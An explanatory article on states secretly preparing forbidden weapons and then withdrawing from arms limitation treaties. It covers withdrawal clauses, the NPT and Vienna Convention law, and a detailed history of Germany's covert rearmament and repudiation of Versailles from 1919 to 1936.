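# Covert preparation followed by open withdrawal from arms limitation treaties

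## How secret preparation and treaty withdrawal fit together

In an arms limitation treaty, states agree to limit or give up some kind of weapon. Many of these treaties also contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out when and how a party may lawfully leave. A state can get around such a treaty through covert preparation followed by open withdrawal. It does forbidden work in secret while it is still a party, then openly renounces the treaty once little work is left. Germany rearmed along these lines after the First World War, and North Korea took a similar path to nuclear weapons. Anyone drafting a treaty to limit the computing power used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems now faces the same problem and must decide how much warning a departing member owes the rest.

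That warning is usually a notice period, the time that must pass between a state's announcement that it is leaving the treaty and the day it is no longer bound by it. The other parties can use this time to persuade the state to stay or to prepare for what it will do next. How much the notice period helps them depends on how far the state's own preparations have already gone.

### Three routes to a forbidden capability

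Breakout means openly abandoning a limit and racing to acquire the forbidden capability. The state accepts that its rivals will know from the first day, but bets that it can finish before sanctions, an attack or a rival programme can stop it. This makes sense mainly when the work can be done quickly.

Sneakout means acquiring the forbidden capability in secret while still claiming to comply with the treaty. The state announces nothing, at least until it has the capability, and the other parties can learn of the work only through inspections, intelligence or a leak. The state has to hide every stage, including late ones such as testing and deployment, which tend to be the hardest to hide.

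In covert preparation and exit, a state works in secret under the treaty for as long as secrecy is useful, then renounces the treaty and finishes the work in the open. The renunciation may be a lawful withdrawal under the treaty's withdrawal clause or a repudiation, in which the state declares itself free of the treaty without any legal right to leave. Either way, the state no longer has to hide the last stages, and its rivals have less time to react than if the whole project had been open.

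Suppose a treaty bans a weapon that takes 24 months to build and lets any party leave on three months' notice. States taking different routes to the weapon all start on 1 January 2030. The state that breaks out gives notice and waits for it to expire before beginning work. The state on the hybrid route works in secret for 18 months, then gives notice and keeps working while the notice runs.

| Date | Breakout | Sneakout | Covert preparation and exit |
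|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | Announces withdrawal | Starts secret work | Starts secret work |
| 1 April 2030 | Notice ends, work starts | 3 months of work done | 3 months of work done |
| 1 July 2031 | 15 months done | 18 months done | 18 months done, announces withdrawal |
| 1 October 2031 | 18 months done | 21 months done | 21 months done, notice ends |
| 1 January 2032 | 21 months done | Weapon ready, no announcement | Weapon ready |
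| 1 April 2032 | Weapon ready | | |

On the hybrid route, the state does 18 months of a 24-month job in secret, then announces its exit. Its remaining time, meaning the months of work left when it makes the announcement, is six months. If it keeps working through the three-month notice period, other states get six months of warning. If it stops work during that period, they get nine. In an open breakout, where the state does no work in secret before the announcement, the warning in the same two cases is 24 and 27 months respectively.

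If the other parties need a year to respond effectively, for example by building a defence against the weapon, the open breakout gives them that year even if the treaty requires no notice. The hybrid gives them less than a year, whether or not the state pauses work during the three months' notice. Doubling the notice to six months would give them exactly a year, but only if the state stops work the day it gives notice, and a state that has broken the treaty for 18 months has little reason to start observing it for the last six. If it keeps working, no length of notice changes the date on which the weapon is ready. If it had done 21 months of the work in secret instead of 18, it would finish on the day its three months' notice ran out.

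Notice still has some value in such a case. It alerts anyone who suspected nothing, and the state remains a party during the notice period, so inspectors keep whatever rights the treaty gives them. The example also assumes that the work stays completely secret for a year and a half. If an intelligence service found it after ten months, the other parties would have 14 months of warning instead of six. A longer notice period could not help as much against a state that keeps working during it.

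### What a withdrawal clause contains

A withdrawal clause can specify the grounds on which a party may leave, whether it must give reasons, whom it must notify, and how long it must then wait. Outside arms control, clauses usually don't specify grounds or require reasons. The legal scholar Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, describes the typical notice as a stylized letter of two or three paragraphs that gives the date of departure and little else. Some clauses restrict the timing instead, by ruling out withdrawal for the first few years or allowing it only at set intervals. Arms control agreements are the most notable group that requires a state to explain its withdrawal, but the state generally decides for itself whether its explanation is good enough.

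The usual model for treaty withdrawal is Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its first paragraph lets a party leave when, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have endangered its "supreme interests". The party must give all other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice, and the notice must state which events it believes have done so.

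Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, trace the clause's supreme-interests formula, duty to notify the other parties and three-month notice period to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The drafters of the NPT added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons. The Soviet Union had doubted that the treaty needed a detailed clause, since in its view a sovereign state could always leave. The United States insisted on one, arguing that the Senate would not ratify the treaty without it.

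The two governments deliberately left the grounds vague. During the test-ban talks the Soviet Union did not want to name China as a possible nuclear tester, and the phrase about subject matter covered the case without naming anyone. In the NPT talks American officials emphasized violations by other parties, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if someone had failed to observe the treaty or a third state was supplying nuclear weapons to another. Brazil and Nigeria wanted to make clear that the withdrawing state alone would judge whether withdrawal was necessary. The final text is closer to their view, because a party may leave if "it decides" that the conditions hold. The jurist Schwelb, on whom *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* draws, accepted that each party interprets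 the clause for itself but held that its decision "must nevertheless be made in good faith".

Romania proposed dropping the statement of reasons, and Brazil objected to the role of the Security Council, some of whose members might not be parties to the treaty, but both requirements stayed in the treaty. Nielsen and Simpson argue that the statement puts a burden of proof on the leaving state and allows a faster and more specific diplomatic response. The Council can judge the reasons given, though in their reading it cannot veto the withdrawal. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, the three-month notice period was meant to give the Council time to deal with any exit that might threaten peace. North Korea cut that time to a single day by reviving an old notice.

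The number seems to have attracted little attention. It was taken from the test ban, and Nielsen and Simpson report no notable objection to it in the standard history of the negotiations. They also conclude that the negotiators mostly imagined a party leaving because another party had broken the treaty or a state outside it had done something threatening, and gave little thought to a party leaving without such a cause. A party that had itself been breaking the treaty, and left to finish the prohibited work, is even further from what they imagined.

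Other arms treaties use much the same formula with different notice periods. Most of the figures below come from Finke's (2026) review of earlier treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which was done to recommend a notice period for an AI agreement. Finke lists six months for the NPT, but Article X sets three.

| Treaty | Year | Notice period | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | 2 years | None required |
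| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 3 months | Extraordinary events, no statement required |
| NPT | 1968 | 3 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 3 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | 1991 | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| New START | 2010 | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 12 months | Extraordinary events, no exit during an armed conflict |

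Twelve months is the longest period among the nuclear agreements here, and no state that has nuclear weapons has signed that treaty.

### How common exits are, and why states want them

The best-known data on exit clauses come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties. Helfer reports that 60 percent of these agreements contained an exit clause, including almost all of the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. The most common clauses require notice, usually of twelve or six months. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements from the study. The NPT's three-month notice period is therefore short by general standards, though ordinary for arms control.

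The 60 percent figure is only a rough guide. Most treaties in the sample are bilateral, and an earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 percent. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, gives 70 percent for a later sample. The same chapter's 19 percent figure is for escape clauses, which let states set obligations aside without leaving the treaty. Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent, had no exit clause, escape clause or end date. The low share of security agreements with exit clauses matters more here, because a state that wants to leave a treaty without one has to find a basis in general international law or repudiate the treaty.

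States put an exit into a treaty they want to last because they are uncertain how it will turn out, according to Koremenos in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book. States that fear how an agreement may turn out usually keep open some way to renegotiate it, escape from it or leave it, depending on what they fear. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares the exit clause to an insurance policy. More states will join a treaty if they can get out when it goes badly, and they will accept deeper commitments. Few of them use the clause. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the 5,416 agreements in force or on the UN's register in that period.

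A state's treaty partners can withdraw too, and a state that expects them to leave when compliance becomes inconvenient has less reason to invest in compliance itself. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* cites Koremenos and Nau for the point that a long notice period makes sudden opportunistic exits less likely, so it can reassure the parties that stay as well as the party that may want to leave. But Helfer warns that negotiators can make withdrawal too hard, in which case some states will not join and others may violate the treaty when compliance becomes more burdensome.

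Another benefit Helfer lists is that a state with a lawful way out can deal with changed circumstances openly, so it has less need to stay in the treaty and cheat. In this argument, cheating and leaving are alternatives, which is probably right for most treaties. On the hybrid route, however, the state plans to cheat first and then leave. An easy exit could make the secret work more attractive, since the state knows it will not have to hide the final stages.

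### The general law of leaving a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for making, applying and ending treaties between states. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw under the treaty's own provisions, or at any time if all the other parties consent. An attempted withdrawal that meets neither condition has no legal effect. Helfer explains that the state then remains a party and may be in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

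Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In a 1963 report to the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention, Sir Humphrey Waldock had listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. His lists divided the Commission, and the final text is a compromise that relies on the parties' intention and the treaty's nature, both of which are often unclear. State practice is also uneven. The United States purported to leave a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, while the UN Secretary-General rejected North Korea's attempt in 1997 to quit a human rights covenant that has no exit clause.

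Article 60, on material breach, sets out how the other parties may respond. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a basis in the Convention, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Secret work on a banned weapon would normally meet the second test. In a bilateral treaty, the injured party may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as seems to happen when one member of an arms treaty acquires the banned weapon. The other parties can use these rights only if they know about the breach, and in the invented example they don't know about it for the first 18 months.

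A state seeking to leave a treaty might also invoke Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Its conditions are strict: the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach, so one that had armed in secret could not cite the arms race it had set off. Claims under Articles 60 and 62 follow their own procedure, which requires the state to give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections.

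Finally, under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from further performance from the date it takes effect, but does not affect rights, obligations and legal situations that arose under the treaty before then. The state's duties continue during the notice period, and it remains responsible for breaches committed before or during that period. In the example, the state on the hybrid route remains responsible for all 21 months of work it did before 1 October 2031, even if its letter of withdrawal is correct. Helfer argues that these rules discourage states from leaving a treaty in order to break it the next day. They are a weaker deterrent to a state that has already broken the treaty, because it is already liable when it gives notice, three more months of work add little to its liability, and Article 70 does not expressly require it to give up what it built in breach.

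## Germany, 1919 to 1936: secret rearmament and the repudiation of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919 after losing the First World War, had no withdrawal clause. The closest thing to a lawful way out of its arms limits was to persuade the League of Nations, an international organization founded under the treaty, to change them, which Germany never managed to do. The German army and navy secretly evaded the limits on a fairly small scale in the 1920s. Adolf Hitler's government expanded this work from 1933, and in March 1935 Hitler began to renounce the limits publicly.

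Germany therefore took the hybrid route, but less neatly than the state in the invented example. Other governments knew about much of the secret work at the time, and most of the buildup came after the announcement.

### The limits and the inspectors

Part V of the treaty set the arms limits. The list below gives the main ones, taken mostly from the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) and the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses*.

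| Area | Limit |
|---|---|
| Army | 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions |
| Recruitment | Volunteers only, serving 12 years (25 for new officers), with early discharges capped at 5 percent a year |
| Command | No General Staff |
| Weapons | No tanks, armoured cars or poison gas, and no trade in arms |
| Navy | 15,000 men, 6 battleships, 6 light cruisers, 12 destroyers, 12 torpedo boats, no submarines |
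| Air | No military or naval air force |
| Rhineland | No troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres east of it |

The long terms of service were meant to stop Germany from building up a reserve. A conscript army with one- or two-year terms returns a large class of trained men to civilian life every year, while an army of 100,000 volunteers serving twelve years releases only about 8,000, plus a few thousand discharged early.

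Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, navy and air force, supervised Germany's disarmament. They could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, Germany paid their costs of almost 29 million gold marks. The Military Control Commission, under the French general Charles Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. Its inspectors received lists of depots and arms factories, visited the sites, took delivery of surplus weapons and supervised their destruction.

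The commissions had no enforcement powers. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, compare them to auditors. When inspectors were obstructed, they had to report it to the Allied governments, which then argued about what to do. German liaison officers were supposed to accompany the inspectors but sometimes failed to turn up, and the officer in charge of the site would use their absence as a reason to refuse entry. Other officers delayed visits by warning that a crowd might attack the inspectors. Crowds did stone Allied vehicles in two towns in autumn 1922, but Francis Bingham, the British general in charge of inspecting armaments, thought such incidents exceptional.

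Even so, by 1924 the inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them for civilian work. Nollet acknowledged that by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more war material than Germany had owned at the start of the war.

Inspections all but stopped in 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr industrial region over unpaid reparations and Germany refused to admit French and Belgian officers. Inspections resumed in September 1924 with a general inspection that included almost 800 visits in six weeks. In January 1925 the Allies listed six continuing violations. Germany had revived the General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits, had not converted many of its factories, had not surrendered all its surplus weapons, still organized its police like soldiers, and had not passed all the laws the Allies had demanded. A fuller list in June had thirteen headings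 and several dozen specific charges.

Relations with Germany had improved with the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which it accepted its western borders, and Britain was impatient to end the inspections. In July 1926, when a member of the House of Commons asked whether German disarmament was entirely satisfactory, the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, replied, "No, Sir; I am sorry to say, no" (Hansard, 1926). The Allies still dissolved the Military Control Commission on 31 January 1927. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, their chief military adviser on German disarmament, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *international momentous transition*, a news report of the time, called this untrue and added that Foch knew it better than anyone, but defended the decision, arguing that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe.

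The Commission's final report reached the League on 22 July 1927 and stayed in its archives, the British minister Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1933). Newspapers printed its main findings only in November 1933, after a Belgian senator pressed the matter. According to the summary in *Germany's Obligations* (Papers Past), the inspectors had found hidden stocks of arms, a military budget that rose every year, new fortifications, militarized police, and military training for young people in close cooperation with the army. The army was organized as the treaty required but followed regulations written for the forces of a great power.

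After 1927 the League had the right to investigate, but no government asked it to. Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors had missed no significant evasion, though they add that people who break treaties may not leave documents behind. The conclusion seems a little generous, since Burns and Urquidi also report that the Allies did not learn of the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union until 1926.

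### Schools and test sites in the Soviet Union

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted its 100,000 men to be the core of a much larger force. An office called the Truppenamt took over most of the General Staff's work. A small group inside it, Special Section R, ran the army's cooperation with the Soviet Union, which had not signed the Versailles treaty and was beyond the reach of Allied inspectors. In March 1922 the section signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers, which was to build planes on Soviet soil.

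The most productive of these projects was the air school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, which opened in 1924. It had trained about 120 fighter pilots by 1933 and nearly 100 observers by 1930, when the observer course moved to Brunswick and another 80 were trained there. The Lipetsk school received about two million of the nearly ten million marks that the army budgeted for flying after 1925. In November 1930 the army had 167 flying officers on active duty.

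The army also ran a tank school called Kama, near Kazan on the Volga, from 1929 to 1933. It trained only a few dozen officers, but they could drive and test the prototypes that German firms were building. In 1928 the army had paid Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall to design and build two light tanks each. By 1931 it had ten usable tanks, four light and six medium.

A poison gas factory near Samara was less successful. The Soviets complained that the Germans were withholding information, and the factory closed in 1925. In Germany, large chemical companies such as I.G. Farben refused to help, apparently because they feared it would hurt their foreign business. By 1931 some officials in the Truppenamt doubted that gas work was worth continuing.

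The leading ministers of each German cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea of the army's secret work, and some supported it, although Seeckt wrote in 1922 that even the official knowledge of the German government "must be entirely excluded" from the Soviet negotiations. The cooperation with the Soviets became public in 1926. The Allies withdrew their inspectors soon afterwards without stopping it, and Lipetsk stayed open for another seven years.

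### A Dutch front company and the navy's hidden money

The navy's main aim was to preserve its knowledge of how to build submarines. In 1922 German shipbuilders set up a design office in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, and staffed it with Krupp's naval designers. The navy subsidized the office and kept in touch with it through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. The office designed a 750-ton submarine built at Cadiz in Spain, which became the model for the later U-25 and U-26, and 250-ton boats built in Finland, which became the prototypes for U-1 to U-24.

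German officials maintained that the treaty did not forbid German firms to work abroad. Burns and Urquidi partly accept this, at least for private firms, even those with military subsidies. But this reading is narrow. Under the treaty, Germany could not "construct or acquire" any submarine, and in this case the navy was paying for the designs, following the work closely and planning to use the results.

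Much of the money passed through Captain Walther Lohmann, a logistics officer who took charge of the navy's secret funds in early 1923. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, the funds began with at least $25 million from the sale of warships that the Allies had ordered scrapped. Lohmann later received about $2.5 million that parliament had voted during the Ruhr crisis, and about $2.25 million from other sources. He bought control of a Berlin bank to pay the money out. The only inspector who checked the accounts was one Lohmann had chosen, and he had no authority to question Lohmann's spending.

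Lohmann spent some of the money well, helping to pay for the submarine design office, the Cadiz boat, secret motor torpedo boats, several successful aircraft prototypes and a flying service that trained a dozen young naval officers a year. But he came to believe he could refill the funds through business. He backed a company that planned to raise sunken ships by freezing the water around them, and another meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes. He also put more than $2.5 million into Phoebus, a film company with a capital of about $1 million, partly in the hope of using its foreign offices for espionage.

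In August 1927 Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, exposed the film subsidies. He seems to have taken them for an attempt to help the political right and did not know about the secret weapons work. To keep that work hidden, the cabinet put pressure on the newspaper, spoke to party leaders and announced the resignations of the defence minister and the navy's commander. Lohmann was forced to retire but was not court-martialled, because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations. One Communist deputy correctly told parliament that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but he added such wild claims about a capitalist plot that German papers did not print his charges.

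The scandal ended Lohmann's career but not the secret work. The cabinet set up a commission of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the chief state auditor to approve all clandestine military projects. This made the civilian government formally responsible for the evasion after 1927. Under this better management, spending on illegal operations tripled, from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The CIA article found no sign that British or French diplomats had even raised the affair with Berlin, and suggests it is more likely that their governments chose to ignore it than that their intelligence services missed it.

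### What Germany had by early 1933

The services had also hidden old weapons. In February 1927, a month after the inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the cabinet that the army's illegal stocks came to about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns, 400 mine throwers and 675 guns. There was enough ammunition for one day of battle. The navy held 3,675 sea mines, more than three times its permitted 1,065, and had scrapped only ten of the 99 surplus guns taken from old warships.

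The navy planned some of its evasions so that little work would remain once it could arm openly. In February 1932 its commander, Erich Raeder, ordered new fast patrol boats to go into service without their torpedo tubes. Crews would fit the tubes to one boat at a time for tests, then return them to the arsenal, ready for immediate fitting. According to the trial transcript in the Nuremberg Trials Project, all the boats were to receive their tubes as soon as the political situation allowed.

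But Germany was still weak overall. In 1931 the army had 70 military aircraft and ten tanks. In March 1933 its command reported having enough ammunition for 14 days of war with Poland. Since 1925 the army had planned to mobilize 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, in a crisis, but its weapons office thought this unrealistic and prepared for 16 divisions. In 1929 France had over 350,000 soldiers in Europe alone, and Poland had over 250,000.

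British officers knew a good deal about these violations. In January 1930 the head of the British army, General George Milne, described eight kinds, including short-term recruits, work on forbidden weapons and arms production through foreign firms. Two years later Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, the military attaché in Berlin, reported that the army was training with dummy anti-tank guns in which only the barrel and a few other parts were wooden. He thought that if the Germans were secretly making real barrels, they could equip every unit within hours.

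Milne did not consider the German army a threat to peace, and Marshall-Cornwall believed that what it had done so far could be justified as self-defence. But both could see what the work was leading to. Milne wrote that the secret evasions were meant to prepare for a much bigger army later, "when the political situation may permit it".

### Large-scale rearmament before the announcement

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and soon told his cabinet that rearmament would come first in the budget. The army grew slowly at first, but late that year he decided to triple it to 300,000 men in 21 divisions.

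| Date | Mueller-Hillebrand | Castellan |
|---|---|---|
| April 1933 | 102,000 | 130,000 |
| October–November 1933 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| April 1934 | 170,000 | 215,000 |
| October–November 1934 | 240,000 | 290,000 |

Even on the lower estimate, the army was well over twice its legal size several months before Germany announced anything. German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg* reports that about 2,800 companies had direct arms contracts and that Krupp disguised its tank production as tractor production. Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another 100 in 1934.

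Much of the money came from Mefo bills, devised by Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the central bank. Mefo was short for the Metallurgical Research Company, a shell company with capital of only one million marks. Instead of invoicing the government, an arms manufacturer drew a bill on Mefo, which promised payment at a later date. Mefo accepted the bill, the government guaranteed it, and the central bank would exchange it for cash. The bills nominally ran for three months but could be extended for years. Under this arrangement, the spending did not appear in the published budget or as government borrowing.

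Germany had issued about 12 billion marks' worth of these bills by the time it stopped in 1938. At the 1920s exchange rate, that is roughly a hundred times the money Lohmann had handled. The comparison is rough because Lohmann paid only for naval projects, but it gives an idea of how much rearmament grew after 1933. The bills hid how much Germany was spending more than they hid the fact that it was arming.

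In September 1933 the navy also drew up a list of 44 breaches of the treaty, many with notes on how to explain them away. The note on its excess machine guns reads "Can be made light of", and the note on the construction of submarine parts reads "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied."

The French could see much of this rearmament. In October 1933 General Maurice Gamelin told the British attaché in Paris that the German army had about 140,000 men and was working towards 21 divisions. This was quite accurate, although Germany had not yet admitted to exceeding the treaty's limit on troops.

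### Leaving the treaty in stages

Germany's first open break was with international talks, not the arms limits themselves. On 14 October 1933 it left the Disarmament Conference in Geneva and announced that it would leave the League. The League's founding document, quoted in *The First World War and the Peace Treaties*, required a departing state to give two years' notice and to have fulfilled all its international obligations, which Germany had not done. The notice would run out in October 1935. Leaving the League would not have released Germany from Part V in any case.

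Eleven days later the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ordered the armed forces to prepare in the "strictest secrecy" for military resistance to sanctions. No sanctions came, but Hitler still waited almost a year and a half before he admitted to any rearmament. He probably waited because of the Saar, a coal region under League administration whose people were to vote on its future in January 1935. A serious open violation might have led France to occupy it. The Saar voted to return to Germany, which took it back on 1 March 1935.

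The announcements followed within days. On 9 March the air minister, Hermann Göring, revealed that Germany had an air force. On 16 March the government published a law that reintroduced conscription and set the size of the army at 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men. The treaty allowed ten divisions. Hitler called in the British, French, Italian and Polish ambassadors the same day to give them the text, with no notice period.

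For a while Hitler publicly upheld the rest of the treaty. On 21 May he told parliament that Germany no longer felt bound by the disarmament articles but would respect the territorial ones, including the demilitarization of the Rhineland. That day his government passed a secret law on the defence of the Reich. Blomberg had already ordered the services on 2 May to prepare a surprise operation called "Schulung" (training). The order does not name its target, but the Nuremberg prosecutors, in a text reproduced in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*, took it to be a plan to reoccupy the Rhineland.

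On 18 June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that allowed the German fleet to reach 35 percent of the combined tonnage of the British and Commonwealth fleets. The limit for submarines was 45 percent, which Germany could exceed after giving notice and discussing it with Britain. The agreement ended the naval clauses of Versailles as far as the two countries were concerned, though the clauses technically remained in force for everyone else.

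On 7 March 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland. Hitler argued that a new alliance between France and the Soviet Union had destroyed the Locarno treaties, and said that Germany had no territorial claims in Europe.

### The first submarines

The submarines are the clearest example of how little work secret preparation can leave for the day of the announcement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1922 | Design office opens in the Netherlands |
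| 1926 | Navy arranges for a prototype at Cadiz |
| September 1933 | Navy lists submarine parts among its treaty violations |
| November 1934 | Raeder asks for six boats to be assembled in early 1935 if a crisis comes |
| Early 1935 | Hitler permits the assembly of twelve boats |
| 16 March 1935 | Germany announces conscription |
| Late April 1935 | Germany tells Britain that it is building submarines |
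| Middle of June 1935 | First boats launched |
| 18 June 1935 | Britain accepts a German submarine fleet |

Hitler told Raeder in June 1934 to keep the submarines completely secret, and the note of their conversation also mentions the Saar vote. In November, Raeder asked to have six boats assembled during the tense first months of 1935, and Hitler said he would tell him when to start. A later note on the record states that the order for early assembly never went out and that the first boats were launched in mid-June "according to plan".

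Germany launched its first submarine three months after the law of 16 March, or about seven weeks after its message to Britain in late April, depending on which announcement counts as the exit. Either interval is very short compared with the thirteen years since the design office had opened. If Versailles had required three months' notice of withdrawal, as the NPT later did, and Germany had given notice on 16 March, the notice period would have ended on 16 June, about when the first boats were launched.

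These first boats were small, and Germany started the Second World War in September 1939 with only 57 submarines, fewer than half of them large enough for the Atlantic. Secret preparation had saved years of design and testing, but Germany still had to build the fleet.

### Why the responses were weak

France had the best chance to act before Germany openly repudiated the treaty. In August 1933 it sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments, hoping to take the matter to the League. The British Foreign Office did not reply for months because it was trying to negotiate a general disarmament agreement and feared that an accusation would wreck the talks. The British ambassador in Paris pointed out that the War Office agreed with 90 percent of the French evidence. In December the foreign secretary, John Simon, also told the French that Britain would not be willing to offer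 the kind of information it had as proof. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that if France went ahead there would be "a direct conflict between our two countries". France dropped the matter. The German army was then still closer to its legal size than to the size it reached a year later.

Simon's point about proof was awkward but had some merit. The Control Commission could have reported violations openly, whereas governments could not easily name attachés and spies as sources before the League. According to Burns and Urquidi, ordinary intelligence found violations about as well as the inspectors had. If so, the loss of the inspectors limited what governments could say in public more than what they knew.

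In April 1935 the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in northern Italy and promised to oppose, by all practicable means, any one-sided repudiation of treaties that might endanger the peace of Europe. They agreed on no penalty for Germany's recent repudiation. A few days later the League's Council condemned Germany, with only Denmark abstaining, as the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army* records. Germany rejected the resolution on 20 April and denied that the Council had any right to judge it.

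Nine weeks after Stresa, Britain signed the naval agreement without its two partners. Japan had just given notice that it would leave the existing naval treaties, and Britain preferred a limited German fleet to an unlimited one. But the agreement also legalized submarines and battleships that Germany had started building in violation of Versailles. Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October ended the unity of Stresa.

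Germany did not keep to the new limits either. The new battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* both displaced about 20 percent more than Germany had reported to Britain. The *Scharnhorst* displaced 31,300 tons, against a reported 26,000. In April 1939 Germany denounced the whole agreement.

After Germany remilitarized the Rhineland, the League's Council again found that it had broken its obligations, and again no action followed. The French had good intelligence but misinterpreted it, counting Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers. In February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain had told his government that Germany already had 840,000 men with military training. When German troops crossed the Rhine two years later, the French did not realize how much stronger their own army still was, which was one reason they did not act.

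A disagreement as old as the treaty lay behind all this. France had wanted sanctions for violations since 1920, while many in Britain thought the terms were too harsh and would eventually have to change. Burns and Urquidi believe that either policy might have worked if the Allies had followed it consistently. That is impossible to test, but mixing the two policies clearly failed.

### Germany's justification

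Germany argued that the other powers had broken the bargain first. Part V opens with the statement that Germany was disarming to make a general limitation of armaments possible. In 1919 the Allies also called German disarmament one of the "first steps" towards a wider reduction and promised to open negotiations on that reduction immediately. The general disarmament conference did not meet until 1932. In a speech on 21 May 1935, Hitler claimed that the other powers' failure to disarm had already made the articles invalid.

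Much of this was true, and it persuaded many people, especially in Britain and America, but it was a weak legal argument. In 1919 the German delegation had tried to make its acceptance of the limits depend on other states doing the same "within two years at most". The Allies refused, replying that "Germany must consent unconditionally to disarm in advance". Hitler was therefore relying on a condition that Germany had asked for and failed to get. The Allies had also said that general disarmament would depend in large part on Germany carrying out its own obligations, which the German army had been evading from the start.

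The timing does not help Germany's case either. In December 1932 the main powers had accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments, and the conference that might have worked out the details was still meeting when Germany left it. Other countries' failure to disarm was a good reason to revise the treaty, but a much less convincing excuse for violations that began long before anyone could know whether those countries would disarm.

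### How much the secret work contributed to the strength of 1939

Historians disagree about how much the secret work of the 1920s mattered. John Wheeler-Bennett wrote that Seeckt had got around the disarmament clauses with "staggering success". In his account, the army designed its prototypes between 1924 and 1927 and then, once the inspectors had gone, began to adapt German industry to mass-produce them.

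Berenice Carroll, who studied the records of the army's weapons office, found no such acceleration after 1927. A secret German survey of 1928 listed only three unauthorized firms that were actually making weapons and ammunition. Current and planned output of rifle and machine-gun cartridges came to fewer than 100 million a month, while the army's plan for 21 divisions needed 250 million. Carroll thinks the army concentrated on preparing for a quick increase in production later. Burns and Urquidi go further and argue that most of the gain in strength before 1933 came from things the treaty allowed, such as careful recruitment and good training.

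Carroll seems to be right about quantities. Germany was building about 30 military aircraft a month in 1933 and 425 a month in 1936. It had ten tanks in 1931 and more than 3,000 in 1939. It mobilized over 100 divisions at the start of the war, but had struggled to equip 21 in 1934. Nothing hidden in the 1920s could account for much of that growth. Despite years of planning, the army took more than 18 months to reach 300,000 men after Hitler gave the order, because it was short of weapons. When it expanded further, it ran badly short of trained staff officers.

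Wheeler-Bennett's view holds up better on the question of how soon Germany could start. Tanks give a rough idea of the time saved. The army ordered its light tank designs in 1928, and Krupp delivered its first production tanks in 1933. If Germany had kept to the treaty until Hitler took power and the design work had then taken just as long, the first tanks would have arrived in 1938. Five years is probably too high an estimate, because a government that spent as freely as Hitler's could have sped up the design work. The time saved on submarines and aircraft may have been similar, but nobody seems to have calculated it.

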